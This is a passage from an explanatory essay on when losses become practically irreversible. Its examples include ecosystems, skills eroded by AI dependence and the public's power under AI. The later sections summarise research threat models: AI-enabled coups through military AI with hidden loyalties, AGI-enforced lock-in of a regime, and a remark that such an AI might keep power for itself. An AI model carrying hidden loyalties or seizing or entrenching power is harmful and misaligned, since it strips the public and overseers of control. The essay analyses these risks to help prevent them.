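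The IPCC considers what people can do when it defines limits to adaptation. Its *Glossary* for the latest synthesis report calls a limit "hard" if no action could avoid an intolerable risk, and "soft" if options may exist but are not currently available. A soft limit can move when somebody finds the money or invents a cheaper method.

Doctors face a similar distinction when they declare death after a patient's heart has stopped. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* sets out James Bernat's terms for it. A loss of function is "irreversible" if no known technology could restore it, and "permanent" if it will not return by itself and doctors have decided not to attempt resuscitation. American law requires an irreversible loss, but in practice doctors declare death once the loss is permanent, according to *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration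 with organ preservation in the USA*. Soft irreversibility is close to Bernat's "permanent", which is the weaker of his two terms, although it sounds like the stronger one in everyday English.

*The ethics of donation and transplantation* objects that this makes a patient's present state depend on a prediction about what doctors will do later. It also lists how long doctors waited after circulation stopped, from 2 minutes in Pittsburgh to 20 in Sweden. The objection is serious for death because the law requires a yes or no at one moment. It matters less for a social loss, where the verdict can openly be a forecast with a date and a probability. That forecast is harder to make, though, because nobody controls what a parliament will do in fifteen years, whereas a medical team largely controls whether anyone attempts resuscitation.

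Ecologists have had to decide how much of an ecosystem must disappear before it counts as lost. The International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps a Red List of threatened ecosystems, and it classifies one as "collapsed" only when it is virtually certain that the ecosystem's defining features have gone from every place where it occurred (IUCN 2024). Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, assume that the Aral Sea in central Asia collapsed between 1976 and 1989, when most of its native species disappeared. Farmers had diverted its rivers for irrigation, but the sea still held between a third and 70% of its former water. An institution can likewise lose its function while it still has a building and a payroll.

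### A test in five parts

A testable claim has to specify the level to which the function would have to return, as well as the function itself, the people able to act, their budget and the period. An example is "The national government will not restore, within 15 years and for at most £40 million a year, an inspectorate that visits every abattoir four times a year." Anyone can check that claim after fifteen years. If the claim is only that food inspection "is gone for good", two people can argue about it for years when they disagree only about how many visits a restored service would have to make.

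The next step is to estimate the chance of recovery on those terms. A loss might count as practically irreversible if that chance is below 5%, but any cutoff is arbitrary, since a loss at 4% hardly differs from one at 6%. Keith and colleagues use several grades for an ecosystem's risk of collapse. An ecosystem is critically endangered if its chance of collapse is at least 50% within 50 years, endangered if it is at least 20% within 50 years, and vulnerable if it is at least 10% within 100 years. A planner would learn more from similar grades for the chance of recovery than from a single cutoff.

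### What to look for

IUCN gives five reasons why collapsed ecosystems rarely recover, even though many could in theory. Some components may no longer exist, the original threat may still be operating, or ecological barriers and long delays may hinder recovery. Restoration may also be technically infeasible or too expensive, or it may need continuous effort that people rarely keep up. Most of these reasons have counterparts in a society, which suggests the following signs.

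| Sign | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Practitioners and records | How many people have done the work, how old they are, and whether anyone can use what they wrote down |
| A working example elsewhere | Whether another place still performs the function and would teach it |
| Restart cost | What the first working unit would cost, compared with what the people named in the claim could spend |
| Motive and power | Whether one group both wants the function back and can authorise and pay for it, year after year |
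| Continuing decay | How fast each of the other four is getting worse |

Adding the signs up into a score would be misleading, because only some of them can make up for one another. A navigator from another island made up for the lack of Hawaiian navigators, but no number of retired inspectors can make up for a government that does not want inspections.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995, would be easier to restore because there are good records, a working example and a low restart cost, but the motive and power to restore it are weak. Whether the loss is practically irreversible also depends on which function is said to be lost. A separate office with its own board is unlikely to return within ten years, but regular technology assessments for Congress have already partly returned.

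### The chance of ever recovering

Whether a loss is ever repaired depends on a race between the people who might restore it and the decay of what they need. Let r be the yearly rate at which losses of a certain kind recover while the recovery window is open, and c the yearly rate at which the window closes. If both rates stay constant:

chance of ever recovering = r / (r + c)

chance of recovering within T years = r / (r + c) × (1 − e^(−(r + c)T))

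With a recovery rate of 2% a year and a closing rate of 3%, the chance of ever recovering is 40%, because for every two losses that recover, three lose the means of recovery. The chance of recovering within 50 years is about 37%, so waiting longer adds very little. At the same closing rate, the 50-year chance would fall below 5% only if the recovery rate were no more than about 0.2% a year.

Doubling the recovery rate to 4% raises the chance of eventual recovery to 57%. Halving the closing rate to 1.5% has the same effect, and might only require someone to keep the records and pay a few retired experts to teach. But the first policy works faster, giving a 55% chance of recovery within 50 years, compared with 47% for the second.

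The rates are hard to estimate well. If researchers followed closed agencies for a combined 500 years in which revival was still possible, and ten came back, their best estimate of the recovery rate would be 2% a year. But with so few revivals, anything from about 1% to 3.7% would be plausible. With a closing rate of 3% a year, the chance of ever recovering could then be anywhere between 24% and 55%.

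The rates also change over time. A scandal or an election can make recovery much more likely for a year or two, and the window may close suddenly instead of steadily. If the window stayed open for 33 years and then closed suddenly, a 2% recovery rate would give a 48% chance of recovery, compared with 40% under steady closure. The formula is most useful for comparing policies and ruling out claims that no plausible rates would support.

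### Two ways to be wrong

A long period without recovery is weaker evidence than it seems that a loss is practically irreversible. The technology office has been closed for 31 years. If it had a 2% chance of being revived each year, it would still stay closed that long more than half the time. The long closure is evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, because the office would then stay closed that long only about 4% of the time.

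Checking whether the window is still open is more informative than counting the years since the loss. In the example with rates of 2% and 3%, an observer who knows only that 50 years have passed without recovery should put the remaining chance of recovery at about 5%, but one who can also see that the teachers, records and supporters are all still there should put it at 40%, the same as on the first day.

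Declaring a loss final too early can make it final. If a government does this, volunteers may give up and funders may turn to other causes. If the recovery rate falls from 2% to 0.5% as a result, the chance of ever recovering drops from 40% to 14%, and the declaration will probably look correct. Revivalists kept working on Manx after academics had pronounced it dead, but not every cause has such stubborn supporters. People who profit from a loss, such as the owners of careless slaughterhouses, also have a reason to say it is too late to act.

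The opposite mistake is to miss the chance to reverse a loss out of overconfidence, as the makers of Fogbank did. This mistake is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens when the last person who could have taught the work retires.

Giving up too early is usually the worse mistake if preserving the means of recovery costs little. But false hope may do more harm if an attempt at recovery would take money from something people need more.

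### Warning signs before a loss

It would be more useful to have a warning before a loss than to judge afterwards whether it is practically irreversible. Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the lake model with b = 0.52, a small disturbance shrinks by half in 2.5 units of time when the inflow is 0.05, but takes 7.2 units when the inflow is 0.07, just short of the tipping point.

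This slowing changes the data in two ways. Because old disturbances take longer to fade, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. Disturbances also pile up, causing larger swings and so a higher variance. In the lake, random weather of the same strength would produce nearly three times as much variance at the higher inflow. For a hospital, the equivalent might be the time it takes to return to normal staffing after a bad winter. If that time grows from two months to six, the hospital is probably losing its ability to absorb shocks.

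The evidence for such signals is weaker than it looks when it comes from past collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed this by simulating an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions never worsened, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation before they collapsed.

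This happens because a population can collapse by chance only through a run of bad years. During such a run, each count is close to the previous one and far from the average, which raises both measures. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the signals had given a correct warning. But at the time of the supposed warning, each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse.

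The paper's title refers to a mistake about evidence in court. The chance that an innocent person matches a witness's description may be tiny, but a city of millions can still contain several innocent people who match. Similarly, a warning signal can precede most losses and still predict them poorly. For example, 20 of 1,000 towns might lose their bus networks, 15 of them after showing the signal. If a fifth of the other 980 towns also showed it, only 15 of the 211 towns with the signal, or 7%, would have lost their buses.

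Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge that systems slow down before some tipping points. They recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, which avoid the bias because researchers can count the copies that survive. They also tried fitting a model of an approaching tipping point to each record, which produced no false alarms in the 266 cases, although they warn that this method is not immune to the problem. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they accept that purely random collapses may never be detectable in advance.

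Societies can rarely run such experiments, so researchers should at least include in their studies the towns and agencies that survived. Even a reliable signal would warn only that a loss was near, not how hard it would be to reverse. Before a lake tips, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, whether or not it can return to its earlier state afterward.

### Why the verdict changes decisions

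Closing a public service would save £10 million, but there is a 20% chance that the country will later need it. If the government could then rebuild it for £15 million, closing it has an expected value of £7 million (10 − 0.2 × 15). If nobody could rebuild it and the country would lose £60 million, closing it has an expected value of −£2 million (10 − 0.2 × 60). Whether the service could be rebuilt therefore changes the right decision, even though the saving and the chance of needing the service stay the same.

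The government may need only a rough estimate of p, the chance that it could rebuild the service in time. Closing is worth −2 + 9p, which is positive when p is above 22%. An adviser who is sure that p is between 40% and 70% can therefore recommend closure. A range of 10% to 40% would justify more research, and might also justify paying to preserve the means of rebuilding. If spending 1 on records and a few trained staff made rebuilding certain, closing would be worth 6.

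Waiting may be better still. Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined decisions of this type in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*. In Sunstein's account, they imagine authorities who must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers before they know what each choice is worth. Only preserving the forest lets the authorities change their minds when they know more. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the expected benefit of logging should therefore be reduced to reflect the loss of that option.

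The public service example shows how large that adjustment can be. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the country needs the service, but closing it then would save 9 instead of 10. It would close the service only if nobody needed it, which has a probability of 0.8, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the service could never be rebuilt, the best choice without waiting would be to keep it open, which saves nothing, so waiting gains 7.2. If it could be rebuilt for 15, closing it immediately would already be worth 7, so waiting gains only 0.2.

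Fisher later listed the conditions for this argument to hold. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The second condition matters because a government that learned nothing from a year's delay would have paid 1 for no benefit.

Irreversibility alone also does not justify caution. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special policy. He adds that some losses matter because they are unique, and people do not value a species or a friendship in the way they value money. For such a loss, the figure of 60 may be a poor summary of what is at stake, even if a planner has to write something down.

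### When waiting is irreversible too

Sunstein's main objection to a simple rule of caution is that every option may cause irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on equipment to cut them cannot be recovered if the threat turns out to be smaller than expected. Replacing coal with nuclear power reduces one lasting risk and creates another. Fisher thought that theory alone could not settle whether uncertainty about the climate called for more spending now or less. Sunstein believes the investment is justified because the likely losses from climate change are large, not just because they are irreversible.

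The same problem arises with the public service. The calculation assumed that a year's delay would lose only 1, as if the government could spend the savings just as well next year. If the savings would have paid to vaccinate children before an epidemic this winter, closing the service a year later might be worth only 1 instead of 9. Waiting would then be worth 0.8, which is still better than closing a service that nobody could rebuild, but much worse than closing one that the government could rebuild for 15.

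## Dependence on AI and the loss of fallback capacity

*Fallback capacity* is the ability to perform a function without the system that now performs it. When an organisation adopts AI, its staff can gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves, even as the work gets faster and cheaper. A government that plans to close a service can ask beforehand whether anyone could rebuild it, but an organisation that adopts AI may never ask, because it isn't closing anything.

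Suppose 50 clerks in a benefits office assess 1,000 claims a day, and the office buys an AI system to assess most of them. For the first few months the clerks could take the work back overnight, but after two years they are out of practice. The office stops hiring trainees, because the AI now handles the simple claims that trainees used to learn on. Then it dismisses most of the clerks and stops updating the manual. Finally, the housing department redesigns its service around decisions that arrive in seconds, which even the original 50 clerks could not provide. Each step saves money and makes the AI harder to remove. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later steps.

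### Skills that people stop using

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they used it for some patients but not others, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

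*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in this study. It notes that the study was not randomised, so the drop could also reflect the season, a different mix of patients or some other change over time. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

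Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary, because it appeared while those doctors were still using the software for other patients.

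The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in the Polish study. The software also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and afterwards they did no worse than at the start. But they had gained about 17 months of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

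Beginners who rely on AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a trial from the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do well on the quiz, while those who let it write the code tended to do badly. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The trial also tested people right after a single session, so it doesn't show how AI use affects skill over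 a career.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly concludes that coding agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, improve productivity but harm understanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) complicates the idea that people learn less because AI lets them stop thinking. Twenty developers worked to understand unfamiliar code while responding to signals they felt on their skin, a standard measure of mental load. They responded 11.2% more slowly with AI help, which suggests that they were working harder, although they rated the task as about equally difficult. The extra load continued when they later worked without the AI. Nearly everyone answered the final questions correctly, so the experiment could not show whether the AI affected how well they understood the code.

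None of these studies followed the same people through losing and regaining a skill. Research on older kinds of automation suggests which skills fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automatic systems switched off. The pilots were a little rusty at controlling the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. If AI has a similar effect, an office that tests only whether its clerks can still fill in the form may miss a loss of judgement about difficult claims.

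### Fewer trainees

An office that stops hiring beginners keeps its skills until its current staff leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for a decline in the employment of young workers in the payroll records of several million Americans. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

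Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Remote work may explain some or all of the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Beginners need supervision and learn partly by being near colleagues, so remote work makes them less attractive to employers. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work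 each predict a fall in the junior share of new hires when analysed separately. When the researchers include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from chance.

The timing also raises doubts about AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. However, Peter Cappelli, a professor of management, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler measure both remote work and AI use only indirectly. He is also sceptical of the AI explanation, and says employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

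When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 18 percentage points to 15. A gap also appears among jobs that people cannot do from home, including bank tellers and receptionists. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to 9, so part of it may come from the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities.

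More seriously, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll records, which over-represent large firms, but only about 2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to rule out chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. AI probably caused some of it, because the pattern follows the way people use AI, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

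A cut in trainee hiring would lead to the same later shortage of experienced staff whatever its cause. Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year and each works for 40 years, so it has 4,000 members. If the intake drops by 19% for ten years, membership falls by less than 5%, and few people outside the profession will notice. Twenty years after the cut began, the profession has 19% fewer people with between ten and twenty years' experience, even though the intake returned to normal a decade earlier. Higher pay can move those people between employers, but it cannot quickly produce more of them.

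The remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think better management of remote staff could solve the problem they describe. If AI is responsible, firms may need a reason to train people whose work AI can already do more cheaply.

### Replacing an institution's staff

Law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) extend the argument from individual skills to courts, universities and the press in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that such institutions adapt and stay legitimate because people in them exercise expertise, explain their decisions and work with one another. In their view, AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people. Hendrix (2026), introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports that they think this harm does not depend on misuse because the design of AI systems is itself incompatible with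 such institutions. They warn that without rules "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, 2025).

Several organisations that replaced staff with AI soon changed course. The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded that putting cost first had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, although the assistant still handled most enquiries. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot. It reversed the decision within about a month, after the staff's union said calls were increasing and managers had to answer the phones.

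Both companies could recover quickly because many people can learn to answer customers' questions within weeks, and the bank's employees had hardly left. Complaints also alerted the managers to the problem. A US charity, by contrast, did not restore its staffed helpline after a chatbot failed. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association decided to close the helpline and direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Tessa gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and the association withdrew it just before the helpline was due to close, but closed the helpline anyway. The association had cited legal risks and growing demand, and it denied that Tessa was a replacement, so AI was at most part of the reason for the closure.

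Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is closer to Hartzog and Silbey's subject because it involved a government's power over citizens. From about 2015, the welfare agency used an automated calculation to replace much of the checking done by officials. It divided people's annual income evenly across the year and demanded repayments from those whose actual income had varied. The calculation was much simpler than modern AI, but their argument covers all automated decision tools. The scheme supports their claim about accountability, because people who had done nothing wrong had to prove it to an agency that no longer did much of the checking itself. It does not support their claim that dissolution follows, because other institutions corrected the agency. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of debts, and faced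 a royal commission. The correction took years and depended on lawyers, judges and journalists who could still do the work themselves.

These few cases cannot show how often replacement goes wrong, because successful replacements and undetected failures attract little attention. The cases do suggest that recovery is easier when an organisation notices the problem before its former staff have moved on. A court that gradually came to rely on AI for its reasoning might not notice in time, because poor but plausible judgments do not prompt complaints the way poor customer service does.

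### How AI could make losses easier to repair

AI could also bring back skills and services that would otherwise stay lost, by reducing the work needed to rebuild them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Zig. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, which led to repeated crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many such errors automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate them, with no time for other improvements. He says they would never have done it, so the early choice of language was irreversible in practice.

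In May 2026 Sumner made the change in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, some translating the code and others only looking for mistakes in it. The new version passed all the existing tests before Sumner adopted it. It fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and introduced 19 known new ones, which the team later corrected.

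Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. Willison (2026) checked part of Sumner's account and found evidence on his own computer that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, includes a preview of the new version. This confirms that people are using the new version, but not how much labour was saved.

The job was also unusually well suited to AI. The old source code was a complete record of what Bun did, and a test suite with more than a million checks could show whether the translation behaved the same way. Sumner knew the program well enough to plan the work, read the results and correct the process. Even so, most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. In one case, an instruction that had run in every version of the old program was missing from the released version of the new one. The staff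 who remade Fogbank, the warhead material, had a similar problem, but the Bun team could find and fix its mistakes far more cheaply.

AI may also help people relearn skills. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class with active teaching, and in less time. The tutor guided students through problems instead of just giving answers. This design matters. The colonoscopy software marked polyps without teaching beginners how to find them, and it helped them only while it was switched on.

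A government rebuilding its food inspectorate could use AI to turn old reports into training cases, interview retired inspectors and let recruits practise in simulated abattoirs. This might cut years from the work and make the inspectorate affordable again. But the interviews would still miss some tacit knowledge, and an inspectorate's judgements can't be checked overnight with a test suite, as software can. AI also can't provide the political will to rebuild, which has been missing from efforts to revive the US Office of Technology Assessment.

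### When the AI itself has failed

An office that relies on AI to help it rebuild may need that help just when the AI is unavailable. Suppose AI would cut the time to retrain a benefits office from 24 months to 6. If the office lost its clerks through a budget cut, it can plan on 6 months. But if it needs clerks because its AI has failed, there may be no other suitable AI to help retrain them. If the chance of that is 50%, retraining will take 15 months on average and may take the full 24.

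The chance of finding another AI depends on what went wrong. If a supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices, the office may be able to switch to a competitor or run a model it has already downloaded. A security flaw common to many models, a long power cut or a legal ban could remove the alternatives too. Many other offices would then be looking for the same retired clerks.

Italy provided a small test of dependence on AI in 2023, when an order from its data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved in the first two working days after the block began and then recovered. Many people also looked for ways around the block. A later version of the study, with more programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones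 became less productive at routine tasks. Neither version suggests lasting dependence, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so we can infer little from these results about an office that replaced its clerks with AI years ago.

There is little direct evidence on what happens once other systems depend on a working AI. Bun is an example of how this dependence can form. Claude did most of the work of rewriting Bun, and Claude Code now runs on the new version. A serious fault in Bun could therefore disable Claude Code, one of the tools Bun's engineers would use to fix the fault. They could still install an earlier version or reach the model in another way, and Sumner says the new code is similar enough to the old for the team to understand it. These options are part of Bun's fallback capacity, which would shrink if the team stopped reading the code.

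An office can keep a fallback without keeping its whole former staff. If a quarter of the benefits office's claims are urgent, 13 clerks could assess those 250 claims a day at the old rate of 20 per clerk. The other claims would have to wait, but nobody would go hungry because of the failure. The clerks would need regular practice without the AI, including on difficult claims, and the office would need an up-to-date manual and a way to reach its records. The clerks would also cost about a quarter of the old payroll every year, which managers may find hard to defend after several years without a failure.

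Around 2000, the US Navy largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It restored the training as a fallback in the 2010s, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The Navy could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject.

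## Whether AI could make a loss of public power practically irreversible

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to do their jobs, such as clerks and naval officers, which is one reason they have had to give those people something in return. Some researchers think AI could end this dependence by doing their work, and that the public would then lose much of its power to influence its rulers and, if necessary, remove them. This loss could be very hard to reverse, because the public would need power to regain what it had lost.

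### The argument and its evidence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think governments and markets serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because a government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue and one that enrages its soldiers may lose its army. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended influence matters more and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

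In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power in Moscow. The units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building held back, whereas obedient machines might have carried out the order, and the coup collapsed within three days.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rulers and firms need people as workers, soldiers, officials and taxpayers | observed throughout history |
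| That need gives people leverage | observed in many places, but not everywhere |
| AI greatly reduces the need | observed for some office tasks, a forecast for armies and whole governments |
| People who have lost their leverage cannot regain it | a forecast |

The third step has hardly begun in the economy as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues note that American workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, but they expect competition to change this. A firm that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that uses AI to make decisions faster, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Young people may also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, leaving employers with fewer people to hire instead of using AI.

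The fourth step follows from the third if nothing else gives people leverage. A general strike works because production stops. If AI does nearly all the work, a strike costs the owners almost nothing, and the strikers cannot make their work necessary again without first persuading or forcing the owners to change.

### Drift, collapse, coup and lock-in

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the public could lose power without anyone planning it. People might keep their elections and grow richer while AI systems draft the laws, run government offices and make most of the economic decisions. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

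*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a gradual process, but one that ends in a breakdown. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. This difference between the two gradual accounts matters for recovery. After a breakdown, the AI systems may have stopped working too, so people would be needed again, although they might have lost the institutions and skills to organise themselves. In Kulveit and colleagues' future, everything may keep working well, so people would have no obvious moment to rebel.

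Other researchers worry about people who seize power deliberately. A conventional coup needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group might use AI in place of these people. A head of government could order military AI that obeys him alone, or a few employees of an AI company could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the army later buys. One reader commented that such plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, because they could not easily use people to control it, and so they might make it very easy for the AI to keep the power for itself.

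In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how long such a regime could last. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as a person. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a particular constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically load the original to check that later versions still had the same goal.

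*AGI and Lock-in* calls a feature of society "locked in" once most of the uncertainty about its long-run future has gone. This is broader than the lock-in that keeps a group of friends on a messaging app, because it can occur even if the people in power could easily change course. MacAskill regards rulers who could change society but never will as a central case, and under such rulers the public's loss of power would be softly irreversible.

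Each account removes some of the events that have usually brought lost power back.

| What has usually allowed a reversal | How AI might remove it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials refuse orders | machines carry out the orders | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar |
| The economy suffers when rulers neglect the population | production no longer depends on the population | Kulveit and colleagues |
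| Healthy institutions repair damaged ones | many institutions weaken at once | Kasirzadeh |
| The ruler dies | an AGI, or a digital copy of the ruler, pursues the same aims | MacAskill |
| A new generation wants something else | designers choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of children | MacAskill |
| A rival country defeats or outperforms the regime | one power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack | MacAskill |

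### How many causes of reversal would have to go

Suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 4% chance of ending through the ruler's death, a 3% chance of ending through a revolt of soldiers or officials, and a 3% chance of ending through war or economic failure. If these chances are independent and stay constant, the dictatorship has less than a 1% chance of lasting 50 years. If the ruler no longer dies, the chance rises to about 5%. If revolt becomes impossible too, it rises to 22%.

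Even then, the loss is far from practically irreversible. The chance of recovery within 50 years would fall below 5% only if all the remaining causes together gave a yearly chance of recovery of about 0.1% or less. An AI army alone would not make the chance that low, because the ruler could still die and the economy could still fail.

But these causes are not really independent, so an AI army could weaken several of them at once. For example, if the army's machines are already programmed to obey a named heir, a dictator's death may no longer give his generals and ministers much chance to bargain.

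A regime also doesn't need every safeguard on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 59% chance of completing five stages, which take 310 years, and a 35% chance of completing ten, which take over 10,000. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

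The result depends on the assumption that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If each stage instead secured only another 10 years, with the same 90% chance of success, the government would have a 4% chance of lasting 310 years. Past rulers have extended their hold on power many times without coming close to doubling its length each time. MacAskill replies that they lacked the technology. He isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century.

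Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but later listed this claim as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later treated the claim at greater length, but it could show only that lasting control is feasible under stated assumptions about future technology, because there is no working AGI-enforced constitution to study.

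### A grave loss need not last for ever

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with early extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential (quoted in Kasirzadeh). The philosopher Toby Ord considers only humanity, but he also requires a loss from which it could never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020) he includes unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, and divides them into three kinds by who wants them. In the first, nobody wants the dystopia but people cannot coordinate to escape it, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' account. In the second, a few people impose it on everyone else, as they would after an AI-enabled coup. In the third, most people want it because their values have gone wrong. MacAskill thinks a future dictator's subjects would probably want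 his rule, because someone would have designed them to approve of him.

Ord also writes that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh disputes this because many smaller harms could lead to the same outcome. Her objection is useful for preventing such a catastrophe, since a government that watches only for a sudden takeover could miss a gradual one.

A loss of public power can ruin many lives without being permanent. If a government takes away its citizens' vote in 2040 and their grandchildren win it back in 2100, humanity's long-term potential may be intact, but nearly everyone who was an adult in 2040 will have died without regaining the vote. Black Southerners had a similar experience in the century after the Civil War, without AI to enforce it. A temporary loss is also more plausible than a permanent one, because it doesn't require a regime to survive every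 war, invention and change of mind for thousands of years.

### Rulers who need little tax

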